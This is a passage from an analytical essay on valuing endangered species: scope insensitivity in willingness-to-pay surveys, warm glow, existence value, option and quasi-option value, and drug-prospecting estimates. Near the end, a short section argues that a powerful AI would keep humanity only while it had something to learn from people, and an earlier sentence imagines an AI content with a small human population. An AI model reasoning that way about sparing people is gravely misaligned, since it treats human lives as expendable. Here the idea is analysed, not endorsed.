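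Changing the form of payment gives a cleaner test of whether warm glow causes insensitivity to numbers. Bishop reports that Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found no sign of warm glow from paying taxes in a 2005 experiment. The Psychological Science article *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports that a psychological model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay except when the payment was a tax. If warm glow were the main cause of insensitivity, taxes and higher prices should largely remove it. But the bird survey proposed higher prices and the Norwegian oil spill survey proposed a tax, and neither produced an elasticity above 0.14. The test is imperfect because some people treat any payment for a good cause as a donation. Nunes and Schokkaert note that when Schkade and Payne asked people to think aloud, some compared the payment to a charitable contribution.

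Results with ordinary products are hard to explain by either warm glow or good feelings. Bishop describes an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which people paid real money for restaurant vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both. In another, Clark and Friesen sold bundles of orange juice, pens, correction tape and a disposable camera. In both experiments, the value of a part depended on whether people valued it alone or within a larger bundle, as with the rescue equipment in Vancouver. When Clark and Friesen's bundles were to go to charity instead, the inconsistency disappeared, which is the opposite of what warm glow would predict. People also respond weakly to quantity when no good cause is involved. In Li and colleagues' study, 248 people said they would pay an average of $51.80 for five Beatles CDs and $58.53 for ten, an elasticity of about 0.18, though some of them may not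 have wanted ten.

Warm glow is a better explanation of why people offer something for almost any good cause than of why they overlook the numbers. Feeling and the difficulty of judging a number on its own fit more of the evidence, but FORRT's atlas lists no replication of the most direct experiment on endangered animals.

### Whether warm glow should count

The NOAA panel wanted surveys to "deflect" warm glow, but Bishop thinks they should include it. If Helen enjoys helping the bears, she is better off for having helped, and economists don't usually ask why people want the things they pay for. Nunes and Schokkaert support this view by quoting Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the panel. Arrow wrote in 1951 that a person may rank outcomes "by whatever standards he deems relevant".

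Bishop adds the condition that the payment in the survey should match the one people would really make. If Helen gets a glow from donating but none from paying tax, a survey about donations will overstate what she would gain from a tax-funded programme.

Even when a donor's warm glow is real, it is a value she places on giving, not on bears. Suppose she would give $30, with $20 for the glow and $10 for the bears. A charity deciding whether to launch an appeal can reasonably count all $30 as a benefit to her. A court working out damages for dead bears should count only the $10, because whoever killed them didn't take away her chance to give. A government choosing between bears and whales should also ignore the $20 if she would get the same glow from helping either.

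Attitude expression is more damaging to the surveys, because none of the $30 would measure willingness to pay. Helen's answer would show that she cares about bears, perhaps more than about some other cause, but she might have written $3 or $300 with the same feeling. Interviewing more people would make the average answer more precise, but it still would not show what people would pay.

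## Whether it is rational to value a species but not the number of its members

The explanations based on warm glow, feeling and attitude expression all make insensitivity to numbers a side effect of how people give or answer surveys, but some of it may reflect what people want. David, who voted for the whale tax because he thinks the species has value in itself, might offer about the same for 500 whales as for 5,000 because either number would probably be enough for the species to survive.

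### The persistence defence

His reasoning would run like this:

1. What David values is that the species continues.
2. Above some population, more animals hardly change its chance of continuing.
3. He will pay for a programme in proportion to the chance of survival it provides.
4. So above that population, his WTP should hardly change with the number of animals.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. In an invented example, a species will certainly die out without a programme, and David would pay $100 to be sure of saving it.

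| Population under the programme | Chance of survival | David's WTP | Extra WTP per extra animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | $50 | $1.00 |
| 500 | 0.95 | $95 | 10 cents |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | $99 | 0.09 cents |

Between 50 and 500 animals, his scope elasticity is ln(95/50)/ln(10), or about 0.28. Between 500 and 5,000, it is ln(99/95)/ln(10), or about 0.02, as low as in the bird survey. An elasticity close to zero therefore does not by itself show that someone is confused.

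But David's answers are flat only when the programme adds animals to a population that is already fairly safe. Suppose there are 5,000 animals now. He would pay $4 for a programme that prevents a fall to 500, and $49 for one that prevents a fall to 50. The number of animals saved rises only from 4,500 to 4,950, but his WTP rises twelvefold. Someone who cares only about whether the species persists should be very sensitive to losses that bring it near extinction.

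None of the losses in the bird survey put a species at risk, so David should have offered next to nothing to prevent them in all three versions. The defence can explain why the shoppers' answers hardly differed between versions, but not why they averaged about $80.

### Testing the premises

The first premise, about what a person cares about, is false of many people. The *Exxon Valdez* spill threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, so the households that voted to prevent another spill like it must have cared about something besides whether a species survives.

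The second premise is a claim about biology, and population size is an unreliable guide to a species' survival. James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, imagines a scientist who hates rats and flips a coin to decide whether to release a deadly virus. Rats would then be endangered although there are billions of them. He adds that a species can be rare without being endangered. The make-up of a population matters too. If 100 Javan rhinos remain and only one is female, her death reduces the population by 1 per cent but ends the species' chance of reproducing. A respondent who is told only the number of animals has to guess what threats they face and how the population is made up.

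The second premise also depends on how far ahead David looks. Suppose the chances in the table cover one century and stay the same in every later century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for a population of 500 and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, for a population of 5,000. The elasticity between them rises from 0.02 to 0.18. So someone who wants whales to exist in a thousand years has much more reason to prefer the larger population than someone thinking of their grandchildren. James confines his discussion to extinction within about fifty years, and doubts that it would be as bad for the Javan rhino to die out ten million years from now.

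The third premise comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. The defence needs this premise but is also limited by it. If a survey varies the species' chance of survival directly, David's response has to vary in proportion. He can't reply that he cares only about whether the species exists, because the survey is varying the probability that it will.

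The defence also does not cover surveys that vary the number of species, and it does not apply at all to people like Carla, who care about individual animals. For her, 200,000 birds dying in oil is a far greater harm than 2,000, even if the species is in no danger either way.

### Diminishing existence value

David's concern has a threshold built into it, since a species either survives or dies out. Economists more often assume that each additional unit of a good is worth a little less than the one before. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, apply this assumption to things that people value without using them. Let U(y) be the benefit a person gets from y new wilderness parks, and λ the benefit of an extra dollar. If the sums are too small to change how much a dollar matters, then

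WTP(y) = [U(y) − U(0)] / λ

If each new park adds less to U than the last, it also adds less to WTP.

They tested this with a plan to complete Canada's national park system. Biologists had divided the country into 39 natural regions, and ten of them still had no national park. Respondents to a postal survey voted on a one-off surtax that would create one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks. Only 3 per cent of those who voted for the parks thought they might ever visit one, so their answers mostly reflect existence value. The sums are in Canadian dollars:

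| New parks | WTP | Extra WTP per extra park |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115 | $115 |
| 2 | $147 | $33 |
| 4 | $211 | $32 |
| 10 | $212 | $0.19 |

A researcher would have found a clear response to scope by comparing one park with four, but none by comparing four with ten. Rollins and Lyke think this could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. They argue that tests fail when every quantity offered is near the point where people have had enough, because the differences are then too small to detect without a very large sample.

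The parks are more like ten species than ten members of one species, since each would represent a different kind of landscape. The persistence defence therefore can't explain why the last six added so little. Four may have been almost enough, though a fall from $32 a park to 19 cents is very abrupt. In a telephone version of the survey, whose sample matched the Canadian population better, people offered $244 for four parks and $279 for ten, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

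Rollins and Lyke also tested whether people undervalued the last six parks because the survey materials described only the first four in detail. People offered almost the same amount for all ten parks whether or not they had read the descriptions. Rollins and Lyke did not rule out that respondents had reached the most they would give to any such cause. In the Wisconsin study, a respondent who offered $100 for four lakes and $100 for all the lakes told Heberlein and colleagues that $100 was the family's maximum for a programme of that sort.

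Rollins and Lyke also suggest that the bird survey failed because its losses all lay at the flat end of the curve. This doesn't work. If V(N) is the value of having N birds, then preventing the loss of n of them is worth

V(N) − V(N − n)

If each extra bird adds less value than the one before, each further loss takes away more than the one before, so saving 200,000 birds is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. The problem doesn't arise with the parks, because every respondent started from the same 29 regions and considered additions to them.

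### Bounded existence value

WTP can still rise substantially with the number of animals when each one adds less value than the last. If WTP rises with the square root of the number, for example, the elasticity is 0.5 however many animals there are. For the elasticity to approach zero, value has to level off.

Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, studied preferences with this property. Their proof that elasticity can be arbitrarily close to zero assumes that wellbeing can keep rising as a person gets more of a good but can't pass a certain limit. A simple example, for n animals, is

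WTP(n) = $100 × n / (n + 50)

Suppose a person's willingness to pay to protect a population of n animals is 100n/(n + 50) dollars. This amount always rises with n but never reaches $100. Its elasticity, the percentage increase in willingness to pay for a 1% increase in n, is 50/(n + 50), which is 0.5 at 50 animals, 0.09 at 500 and 0.01 at 5,000. A survey could fail to detect a response as small as the last two even if people answered it consistently, so a failed scope test doesn't show on its own that a survey is worthless.

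Amiran and Hagen add that a weak response isn't always acceptable, and that researchers should consider how well things people can buy would substitute for the good. Their proof doesn't show that the people in a particular survey have preferences of this kind, and an analyst free to choose the ceiling and steepness could fit a bounded curve to almost any pair of rising answers. The explanation is more convincing if the same people respond strongly when the numbers are small, or when the survey varies the chance of survival. Whitehead's sea turtle survey, where WTP rose with the probability of survival, is better evidence of a coherent concern for species than a flat response to population would be.

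### People who want fewer animals

A scope test assumes that people want more of the good, and some of the Wisconsin property owners did not. One of them offered $200 to raise the number of wolves to 300 but only $100 to raise it to 800, because 800 might cause problems for people and wolves. The man who feared a public backlash reasoned similarly. Both could want wolves to survive in Wisconsin and sensibly think that a population of 300 was more likely to do so than one of 800.

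Heberlein and colleagues are certain that many of the people who offered more for 300 wolves than for 800 would do the same with real money. They conclude that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a survey to be valid. One respondent who passed, offering $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, admitted knowing very little about wolves and preferred the larger number because it gave a better chance of seeing or hearing one. That is a good reason to pay more, but it concerns use value rather than existence value.

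Their interviews show that coherent reasons exist but not how common they are, because the team chose the 30 interviewees to cover every pattern of response. Some explanations were hard to connect with the question. One person, who offered $500 to protect biodiversity in two counties and the same amount to protect it across northern Wisconsin, talked about deer and hummingbirds in the back yard. This respondent clearly loved nature but doesn't seem to have considered the size of the area.

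### The kind and its members

David could be consistent and still be making a moral mistake. In his first premise, he assumes that a species' continuation matters apart from the animals that belong to it, and philosophers disagree about whether anything matters in that way.

In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Holmes Rolston (1995) argues that a species is a living lineage that passes through individuals and outlasts them. His example is *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub of the American Southeast. When one plant dies, another grows elsewhere in the pinewoods, and this turnover helps the species adapt. When the last plant dies, a history of many thousands of years ends permanently. Rolston calls extinction "superkilling" because it destroys the form of life as well as the individuals. In his view, the species (the type) matters more than any individual (the token), as a novel matters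 more than any one copy of it.

Biologists don't always agree on where one species ends and another begins. Botanists are divided over whether the rare Kankakee mallow of Illinois and a similar mallow in Virginia are separate species. If they are, losing the Virginia plants would be an extinction rather than the loss of one population, though the plants are the same either way. Rolston replies that species, like mountains, can be real without having sharp edges. This is a fair answer to the claim that taxonomists invent species, but it doesn't explain why reclassifying the Virginia plants should greatly change how much they matter.

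J. Baird Callicott also puts the whole first. He defended an ethic concerned with the health of the entire living community, which does not forbid hunting. In a passage from 1980 that James quotes, he writes that the preciousness of an individual deer is "inversely proportional to the population of the species". Taken literally, this makes the headcount irrelevant. If each of N deer is worth k/N, all of them together are worth

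N × k/N = k

whether there are 50 or 5,000. A milder reading is that k/N is what the Nth deer adds. The total then grows with the logarithm of the population, and going from 500 to 5,000 adds about as much as going from 50 to 500. James objects that Callicott's claim is too sweeping, since a very harmful organism doesn't obviously become precious when it is rare.

James explains why one animal can matter more when few are left. A fertile Javan rhino has what he calls progenitive value because it can help the species survive by breeding, and this value is greater when few other rhinos can breed. The last rhino can't breed, but it has persistence value because the species exists for as long as that rhino lives. The rhino has both values because the species is worth keeping, not for its own sake.

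Peter Singer and Tom Regan base moral concern on individual animals rather than species. Singer is concerned with the interests of beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives. Regan holds that an animal has inherent value if it is the "subject-of-a-life", roughly a being with experiences whose life can go well or badly for it. A Javan rhino meets that condition, and so does a white rhino or a cow. The advocacy group Animal Ethics concludes that a species can't be wronged, because it has no experiences. On this view, a conservationist who shoots deer to protect a rare plant sacrifices animals that matter morally for something that doesn't.

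Individualists should care a great deal whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die in oil, but they needn't care whether there are 300 wolves or 800, because a programme that increases the number of wolves mostly brings new animals into existence and may save none that are already alive. They also have trouble explaining why anyone should worry more about the last rhinos than about the same number of cows. Gunn (1980), in *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?*, argues that animal rights can't justify special concern for rare species, and that only an ethic which gives each species intrinsic value can.

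Lilly-Marlene Russow tried to justify that concern without giving species any value of their own. In "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981), she tests people's intuitions on cases that include, according to lecture slides from Manchester University, the snail darter (a small fish that delayed a dam's construction), laboratory rats, malarial mosquitoes and the Appaloosa horse. People don't value all species equally, and they might miss the Appaloosa even though it is a breed, not a species. Russow concludes that people value the beauty of individual animals. They admire tigers rather than the species *Panthera tigris*, and they want more tigers to exist so that they can see them again. In the course notes *MODULE 1*, Kazez (2023) takes this to mean that we should care about tigers because we care about the future people who would never get to see one.

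Under the definitions used so far, that is mostly use value and a bequest motive, which give little reason to save an animal that nobody wants to look at. *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, a review of a book by the philosopher Ian Smith, discusses his example of a chub, an unattractive fish in the Colorado River with no appreciable use.

Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen raise another objection to Russow's account in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Suppose a hiker is as unlikely to see a wolverine, which is elusive but abundant, as to see a member of an endangered species. On Russow's account, the two sightings should be equally special, but seeing the endangered animal still seems more special. Odenbaugh and Tenen think that a species can itself be beautiful, as a piece of music can be beautiful over and above its notes, and that each animal is a larger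 part of the whole when few remain. Their account explains why seeing one of the last rhinos is so moving. It also implies that each rhino becomes a smaller part of something beautiful as the species recovers.

### Distinctiveness instead of a headcount

If the kind is what matters, someone with a limited budget needs a way to compare kinds. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines Noah with an ark too small for every species. Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, give his formula for the priority of species i:

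Rᵢ = (ΔPᵢ / Cᵢ) × (Dᵢ + Uᵢ)

ΔPᵢ is how much protection would raise the species' chance of survival, and Cᵢ is the cost of that protection. Uᵢ is how much people value the species directly, including for its looks or usefulness. Dᵢ is its distinctiveness. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains that this could be measured by how far back the species shares an ancestor with its nearest relative. Weitzman's earlier paper *What to preserve* separates distinctiveness from beauty or majesty. A whooping crane may be magnificent, but it adds to diversity only to the extent that it differs from other species.

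Suppose a lizard has no close relatives (distinctiveness D = 8, utility U = 1) and a popular warbler has many (D = 1, U = 5). Protecting either species would raise its chance of survival by 0.2 and cost $1 million. The lizard scores 0.2 × (8 + 1) = 1.8 and the warbler 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 1.2, so the lizard gets priority regardless of how many warblers there are.

The number of animals affects the score only through the chance of survival and the cost. In David's example, increasing the population from 50 to 500 raises the chance of survival by 0.45, and increasing it from 500 to 5,000 raises it by 0.04. If the two steps cost the same, the first scores about 11 times as high, so Noah would bring many species of similar value to 500 before bringing any to 5,000. Under the best policy, he gives full protection to some species, partial protection to at most one, and minimal protection to the rest.

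Courtois and colleagues point out that this suits a zoo or gene bank better than a forest, where species compete and eat one another. Suppose that raising the prey's chance of survival by one percentage point raises the predator's by half a point, while raising the predator's by one point lowers the prey's by a fifth of a point. If protecting each species costs the same and is equally effective, their revised formula gives priority to the prey unless the predator is worth at least 2.4 times as much. Someone who cares only about species, not their numbers, may therefore still need large numbers of some animals to keep other species alive.

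### Who is left out

David values the species at $99 when 5,000 animals are alive and at $95 when only 500 are. He would therefore accept the deaths of 4,500 animals in exchange for anything worth more than $4 to him, provided the remaining 500 were as safe as assumed in the table. If he is more cautious or looks further ahead, he will want to keep more of them, but beyond some number he has no reason to protect the rest.

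Rolston's version is more demanding. He thinks a zoo cuts a species off from its habitat and from the natural selection that shaped it, so a few dozen captive rhinos would not satisfy him. He wants the species to live and evolve in the wild, which takes more animals and much more land. He still regards the deaths of individuals as part of how a species continues, and he asks for a healthy wild population rather than the safety of every animal in it.

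On James's distinction, if five Javan rhinos remain, they have persistence value together, but none has it by itself because any one could die without ending the species. A person who cared only about persistence would have a strong reason to prevent the loss of all five but, if the other four could still breed, only a weak reason to prevent the loss of any one.

This reasoning applies to our own species too. Sandler and Crane, in *The Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens*, set out an argument that a species is an ongoing life-process with interests that don't reduce to those of its members. If the argument works for whales, it also works for *Homo sapiens*, and a person or powerful AI that cared only about the species' interests could be satisfied with a small, secure population of people and indifferent to what happened to everyone else.

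## Option value and quasi-option value: keeping a species because its loss is irreversible

Someone who doesn't care whether a species exists may still have a reason to keep it. They might want to see it one day, or scientists might find a drug in it, and extinction would rule out both. Economists distinguish two values of this kind. Option value arises when people don't know whether they will want to use something. Quasi-option value arises when they could learn more before taking an irreversible step. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, treated both as separate from existence value.

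### Weisbrod's park

In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod imagined a private owner of a park with irreplaceable trees, such as Sequoia National Park. The owner charges all visitors the most they would pay and still loses money. Closing the park would be efficient if only its visitors valued it, but other people would pay something to keep the option of visiting some day, even though some of them will never go. The owner has no way to charge them, so the park may close although it is worth more than it costs.

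Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give four conditions for option value to be significant: people must be unsure whether they will use a good, they must be unable to store it for later, it must have no good substitute, and restarting its supply must be extremely expensive. An extinct species meets the last condition better than a closed park does.

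Another economist, Long, objected in 1967 that option value was just "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. If an analyst has already counted what future visitors will gain, adding what they would pay for the option to visit counts the same gain twice. Lindsay replied that the option works like insurance, because people pay for relief from uncertainty as well as for the visit they may make.

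### Option price and option value

Later economists resolved this by separating the whole payment from the extra part. The option price is the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to be sure of being able to use something. Option value is what remains after subtracting the expected gain from using it, as Graham-Tomasi, in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, explains:

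option value = option price − expected consumer surplus

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Maria will want to visit the park, and that a visit would be worth $100 more to her than it costs. Her expected surplus is $50. If she would pay $60 now to guarantee that the park stays open, her option value is $10. Long was right that adding the full $60 to the expected surplus would count $50 twice, but the $10 is a separate benefit.

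In 1971 Cicchetti and Freeman interpreted this extra amount as a risk premium, and argued that it would be positive for anyone who dislikes risk. Most people similarly pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. But Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, found that option value could be positive, negative or zero, and Bishop (1982), in *Option value*, reached the same conclusion for people who dislike risk.

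Option value can be negative because paying in advance is itself a gamble. Maria pays whether or not she ends up wanting to visit, so it matters when she will need the money most. Suppose she will want to visit only if she stays healthy, and a dollar will matter three times as much to her if she falls ill. Her option price, X, is the payment at which her gain if healthy balances her loss if ill:

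0.5 × (100 − X) = 0.5 × 3 × X

This gives an option price of $25, so her option value is −$25. Now suppose that she would visit only if she lost her job and could no longer afford holidays abroad, and that a dollar would matter three times as much to her then. The weight of 3 moves to the left-hand side, her option price becomes $75, and her option value is +$25. Schmalensee also found that option value is zero if people can insure against every outcome at fair odds, because Maria could then shift money to the situation in which she needs it most.

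The sign of option value is clearer when the uncertainty is about the park. If Maria knows that she will want to visit but not whether the park will survive, and she dislikes risk, she will pay more than her expected loss to secure it, because the payment removes a risk. With an endangered species, people are often unsure both whether it will survive and whether they will ever want to see it, so an analyst can't assume that leaving out option value understates the case for protection.

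### Waiting in order to learn

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published similar work the same year.

A hypothetical valley contains a plant found nowhere else. Developing the valley now yields $2 million today and $6 million later. Preserving it yields nothing today, but the owner can later either develop the valley and receive $6 million or keep the plant, which has a 25 per cent chance of being worth $20 million and is otherwise worth nothing.

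| Choice | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 + 6 | $8 million |
| Preserve, but learn nothing about the plant | The larger of 0.25 × 20 and 6 | $6 million |
| Preserve, learn what the plant is worth, then choose | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 | $9.5 million |

If the owner will learn nothing, developing now is better by $2 million. If research will reveal the plant's value in time, preserving is better by $1.5 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, $3.5 million. If P is the later value of the plant and D the later value of development, then

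quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the owner chooses after learning, and in the second before. Choosing after learning can't be worse on average, because the owner could always ignore the information. So quasi-option value, unlike option value, is never negative.

The chance to learn matters most when the plant is neither very likely nor very unlikely to be valuable. If the probability that it is valuable is p, preserving and learning is worth 6 + 14p, which exceeds 8 when p is above about 14 per cent. An owner who expected to learn nothing would preserve the valley only if p were above 40 per cent, so the prospect of learning changes the decision when p is between those figures. If p is 0 or 1, there is nothing to learn and the quasi-option value is zero.

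Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the owner preserves the valley. Preserving it also means giving up $2 million today, so the net gain is $1.5 million rather than $3.5 million. The $3.5 million is the amount development would have to yield today before it became the better choice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied quasi-option value (which they call "option value") to a wild relative of maize that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several diseases, so breeders might use it to make maize cheaper to grow. Using partly invented figures, they assumed a 25 per cent chance of any benefit from preserving its habitat. Although the expected future benefit was only $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111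 billion from development, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. Development was therefore justified only if its first-period benefit exceeded that of preservation by at least $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would have developed the land for any immediate gain.

Their model assumes that people learn about the plant through research, whether or not they develop the land. If people instead learn what a forest contains by clearing part of it, they have less reason to wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of the conclusions change when the owner can develop part of the land rather than only all or none of it.

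### The safe minimum standard

Bishop doubted that such calculations could guide decisions about species over the long term. Nobody knows the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, beyond the next decade or two. When he wrote, scientists had tested only about 2 per cent of flowering plant species for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. He preferred the safe minimum standard, which Crowards also favours. In the version Bishop took from the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, society prevents extinction unless the cost is unacceptably large.

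Ciriacy-Wantrup had defended the standard with game theory, treating nature as an opponent and recommending the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. Bishop thought this too cautious. If the worst conceivable loss from extinction were $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to avoid it, however unlikely it was. Bishop compared the standard to fire insurance, which people buy only if it doesn't cost too much.

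A more basic problem with the game theory is that two equally plausible games give opposite answers, as Ready and Bishop found in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a disease would cost society $100 million, a certain plant might provide a cure, and preserving the plant costs $1 million.

| What society doesn't know | Worst loss if it preserves the plant | Worst loss if the plant dies out |
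|---|---|---|
| Whether the disease will strike (the plant does contain a cure) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Whether the plant contains a cure (the disease will strike) | $101 million | $100 million |

If society considers only the worst case, it should save the plant in the first situation but let it die out in the second, where it might pay for the plant and still suffer the disease. The two answers differ only because a worst-case rule leaves out probabilities. If the unknown has a 10 per cent chance of turning out in the plant's favour, preserving the plant leaves society $9 million better off on average in either situation, after paying the $1 million.

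The practical version of the standard depends on what counts as "unacceptably large". Bishop applied it to the California condor, a vulture then numbering only about 50. Its last major nesting area was a promising place to look for oil, and drilling there would almost certainly have wiped out the species. He estimated that leaving the oil and other resources alone cost about $3 million a year. This was perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, so he thought it a small sacrifice.

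The comparison with chewing gum doesn't show where the limit lies. A country that refused to pay $3 million for the condor and one that agreed to pay $3 billion could both claim to be following the rule. In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, Bishop (1978) treated the limit as a question of fairness between generations, because people today bear the cost and people in the future bear the risk. Economists can estimate the cost, but they can't say how much one generation owes another.

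The safe minimum standard still shifts the burden of proof. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, someone who wants to save the condor has to show that it is worth more than the oil, whereas the standard requires someone who wants to drill to show that leaving the oil in the ground is too expensive. The standard is easier to apply to one species than to thousands, because the costs add up. Bishop acknowledged this problem, but he expected most species to be much cheaper to save than the condor, because few of them live above an oil field.

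### What undiscovered drugs are worth

Quasi-option value depends on what people might discover. If neither P nor D is negative, the larger of them can't exceed their sum. So when development is worth more on average, quasi-option value can't exceed E[P], the expected value of what the species might provide, which is $5 million in the valley. The chance to learn about a species is therefore worth very little if its expected value is tiny.

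The most familiar hope is that an unstudied plant will yield a drug. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked what a drug company would pay to have one more species available to test. Suppose that each species has a chance p of yielding the drug, that each test costs c, that success is worth R, and that there are N other species to test first. Then one more species is worth

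(pR − c) × (1 − p)ᴺ

The first part is the expected profit from testing the species. The second is the chance that all the other species fail, since the company needs this one only if they do. The next table uses Simpson and colleagues' figures of $450 million for a success, $3,600 for a test and 250,000 species. The middle row uses their value of p, and the other rows use a lower and a higher value.

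| Chance that a species yields the drug | Expected profit from a test | Chance that all others fail | Value of one more species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | $0 | 14% | $0 |
| 12 in a million | $1,800 | 5% | $90 |
| 120 in a million | $50,400 | About 1 in 10 trillion | Far less than a cent |

Testing another species is hardly worthwhile if useful species are rare, and if they are common, a company will almost certainly find what it needs elsewhere. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* gives the example of caffeine, which is found in both coffee and tea. Simpson and colleagues set the probability that a species proves useful at the level that makes one more species most valuable, about $90 per search. With about ten searches a year for ever and a discount rate of 10 per cent, that becomes roughly $9,400 per species. But saving one more hectare saves only a small fraction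 of a species on average, so even in western Ecuador, the richest area they considered, a hectare was worth about $21.

Rausser and Small (2000) objected in *Valuing Research Leads* that scientists don't test species at random. A fern that thrives among insects may contain a natural pesticide, and researchers developed one anticoagulant after screening the venom of only 70 snake species. A company should pay extra for promising species because they save it the cost of testing many unpromising ones. In their simulation, a hectare in western Ecuador was worth about $9,000. They presented this figure as an illustration and agreed that species with no particular promise would still be worth almost nothing.

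Costello and Ward (2006), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, investigated why the two estimates were so far apart. They repeated Rausser and Small's calculation with the sites in random order, and the value fell only from $9,177 to $8,836. Testing the best sites first therefore explained very little of the gap. Most of it came from other assumptions:

| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on value per hectare |
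|---|---|---|---|
| Plant species available to test | 250,000 | 39,605 | 12.5 times |
| Percentage of species lost when 1% of habitat goes | 0.25% | 1% | 4 times |
| Searches per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | 2.5 times |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | 2.5 times |
| Discounting (a coding error) | 10 | 11 | 1.1 times |

Together these multiply the value by about 344, from $21 to roughly $7,100. Most of the remaining increase comes from allowing some sites to be more promising than others, even if the company searches them at random.

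Costello and Ward then collected a range of published figures for each assumption. Their average for the richest area was $1.23 per hectare if all species are equally promising, or $14 if some are more promising and companies test those first. With equally promising species, the most favourable combination of figures gave $300 per hectare. Costello and Ward concluded that companies looking for drugs would not pay enough to protect much habitat. These estimates cover only what a company would pay, so they leave out much of a new drug's benefit to patients and any use of wild plants in farming. But they make it hard to argue that each species is worth saving because it might contain a cure.

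The value of a species as a possible source of drugs is low because many others could replace it, and it would rise as they disappeared. Costello and Ward estimated that if only 62,500 plant species survived, this value would average about $700 per hectare on the richest land. A company that valued species only for drugs would therefore have little reason to protect them until most had gone.

### Keeping humanity for what it might teach an AI

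Some people have suggested that a powerful AI might keep humanity for its option value. In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AI systems, Chakrabarti (2025) asks them to spare humanity because they will come to know far more than they do now and may discover reasons to want it around. This is an appeal to quasi-option value, and it could persuade an AI that cared nothing for people. But it works only while the AI has something left to learn that requires keeping people alive. Once the owner of the valley knows that the plant is worthless, the quasi-option value is gone and the owner develops the land. Similarly, an AI would lose this reason to spare people once it had learned all it wanted about them, or had stored enough information to go on studying them after they were gone. Even before then, it might need only a few people to study. Chakrabarti accepts that an AI might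 be able to bring humanity back, though this would probably take a lot of resources, and asks any AI determined to destroy humanity to make sure first that it can restore the Earth. But an AI that could easily bring humanity back would have less reason to wait, because extinction would no longer be irreversible.

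## Income and willingness to pay for biodiversity

An owner who delays developing a valley may learn more about its plants. In the meantime, people may also grow richer and become willing to pay more to keep them. How much more depends on the income elasticity of WTP, the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in income:

income elasticity of WTP = (∂WTP / ∂y) × (y / WTP)

Here y is income, and ∂WTP/∂y is the extra WTP that comes with an extra dollar of income. At an elasticity of 0.4, a household whose income doubles will pay 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as much. If it offered $73 for the right whale before, it now offers $96, which is about a third less as a share of its income.

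| Elasticity | WTP if income doubles | Share of income offered | WTP if income rises tenfold | Share of income offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 50% of the old share | Unchanged | 10% of the old share |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 66% | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 76% | 4.0 times | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 87% | 6.3 times | 63% |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged | 10 times | Unchanged |

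### Whether nature is a luxury

Surveys rarely find an income elasticity of WTP above one, though people often describe concern for nature as a luxury that only the rich can afford. Economists call a good a luxury if its income elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that when incomes rise by 10 per cent, people buy over 10 per cent more of it at the same price. In 1994 the economist Daniel McFadden took the survey results as evidence against contingent valuation.

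Flores and Carson (1995), in *The Relationship Between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, replied that the two elasticities measure different things. A rich person may want to buy many more loaves of bread than a poor person without being willing to pay much more for the same loaf. A whale survey measures willingness to pay for a fixed quantity, since every household gets the same whales and can't buy more.

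For a small improvement in a single public good, the two are related by

elasticity of WTP = income elasticity of demand / σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the things people buy can make up for having less of the public good. Suppose that, if whales were for sale, people would want 15 per cent more of them whenever their incomes rose by 10 per cent. Whales would then be a luxury, with a demand elasticity of 1.5. If σ is 3, the elasticity of WTP is only 0.5. If σ is 0.5, it is 3. So neither elasticity reveals the other unless σ is known, and nobody can observe how many whales people would buy at a fixed price.

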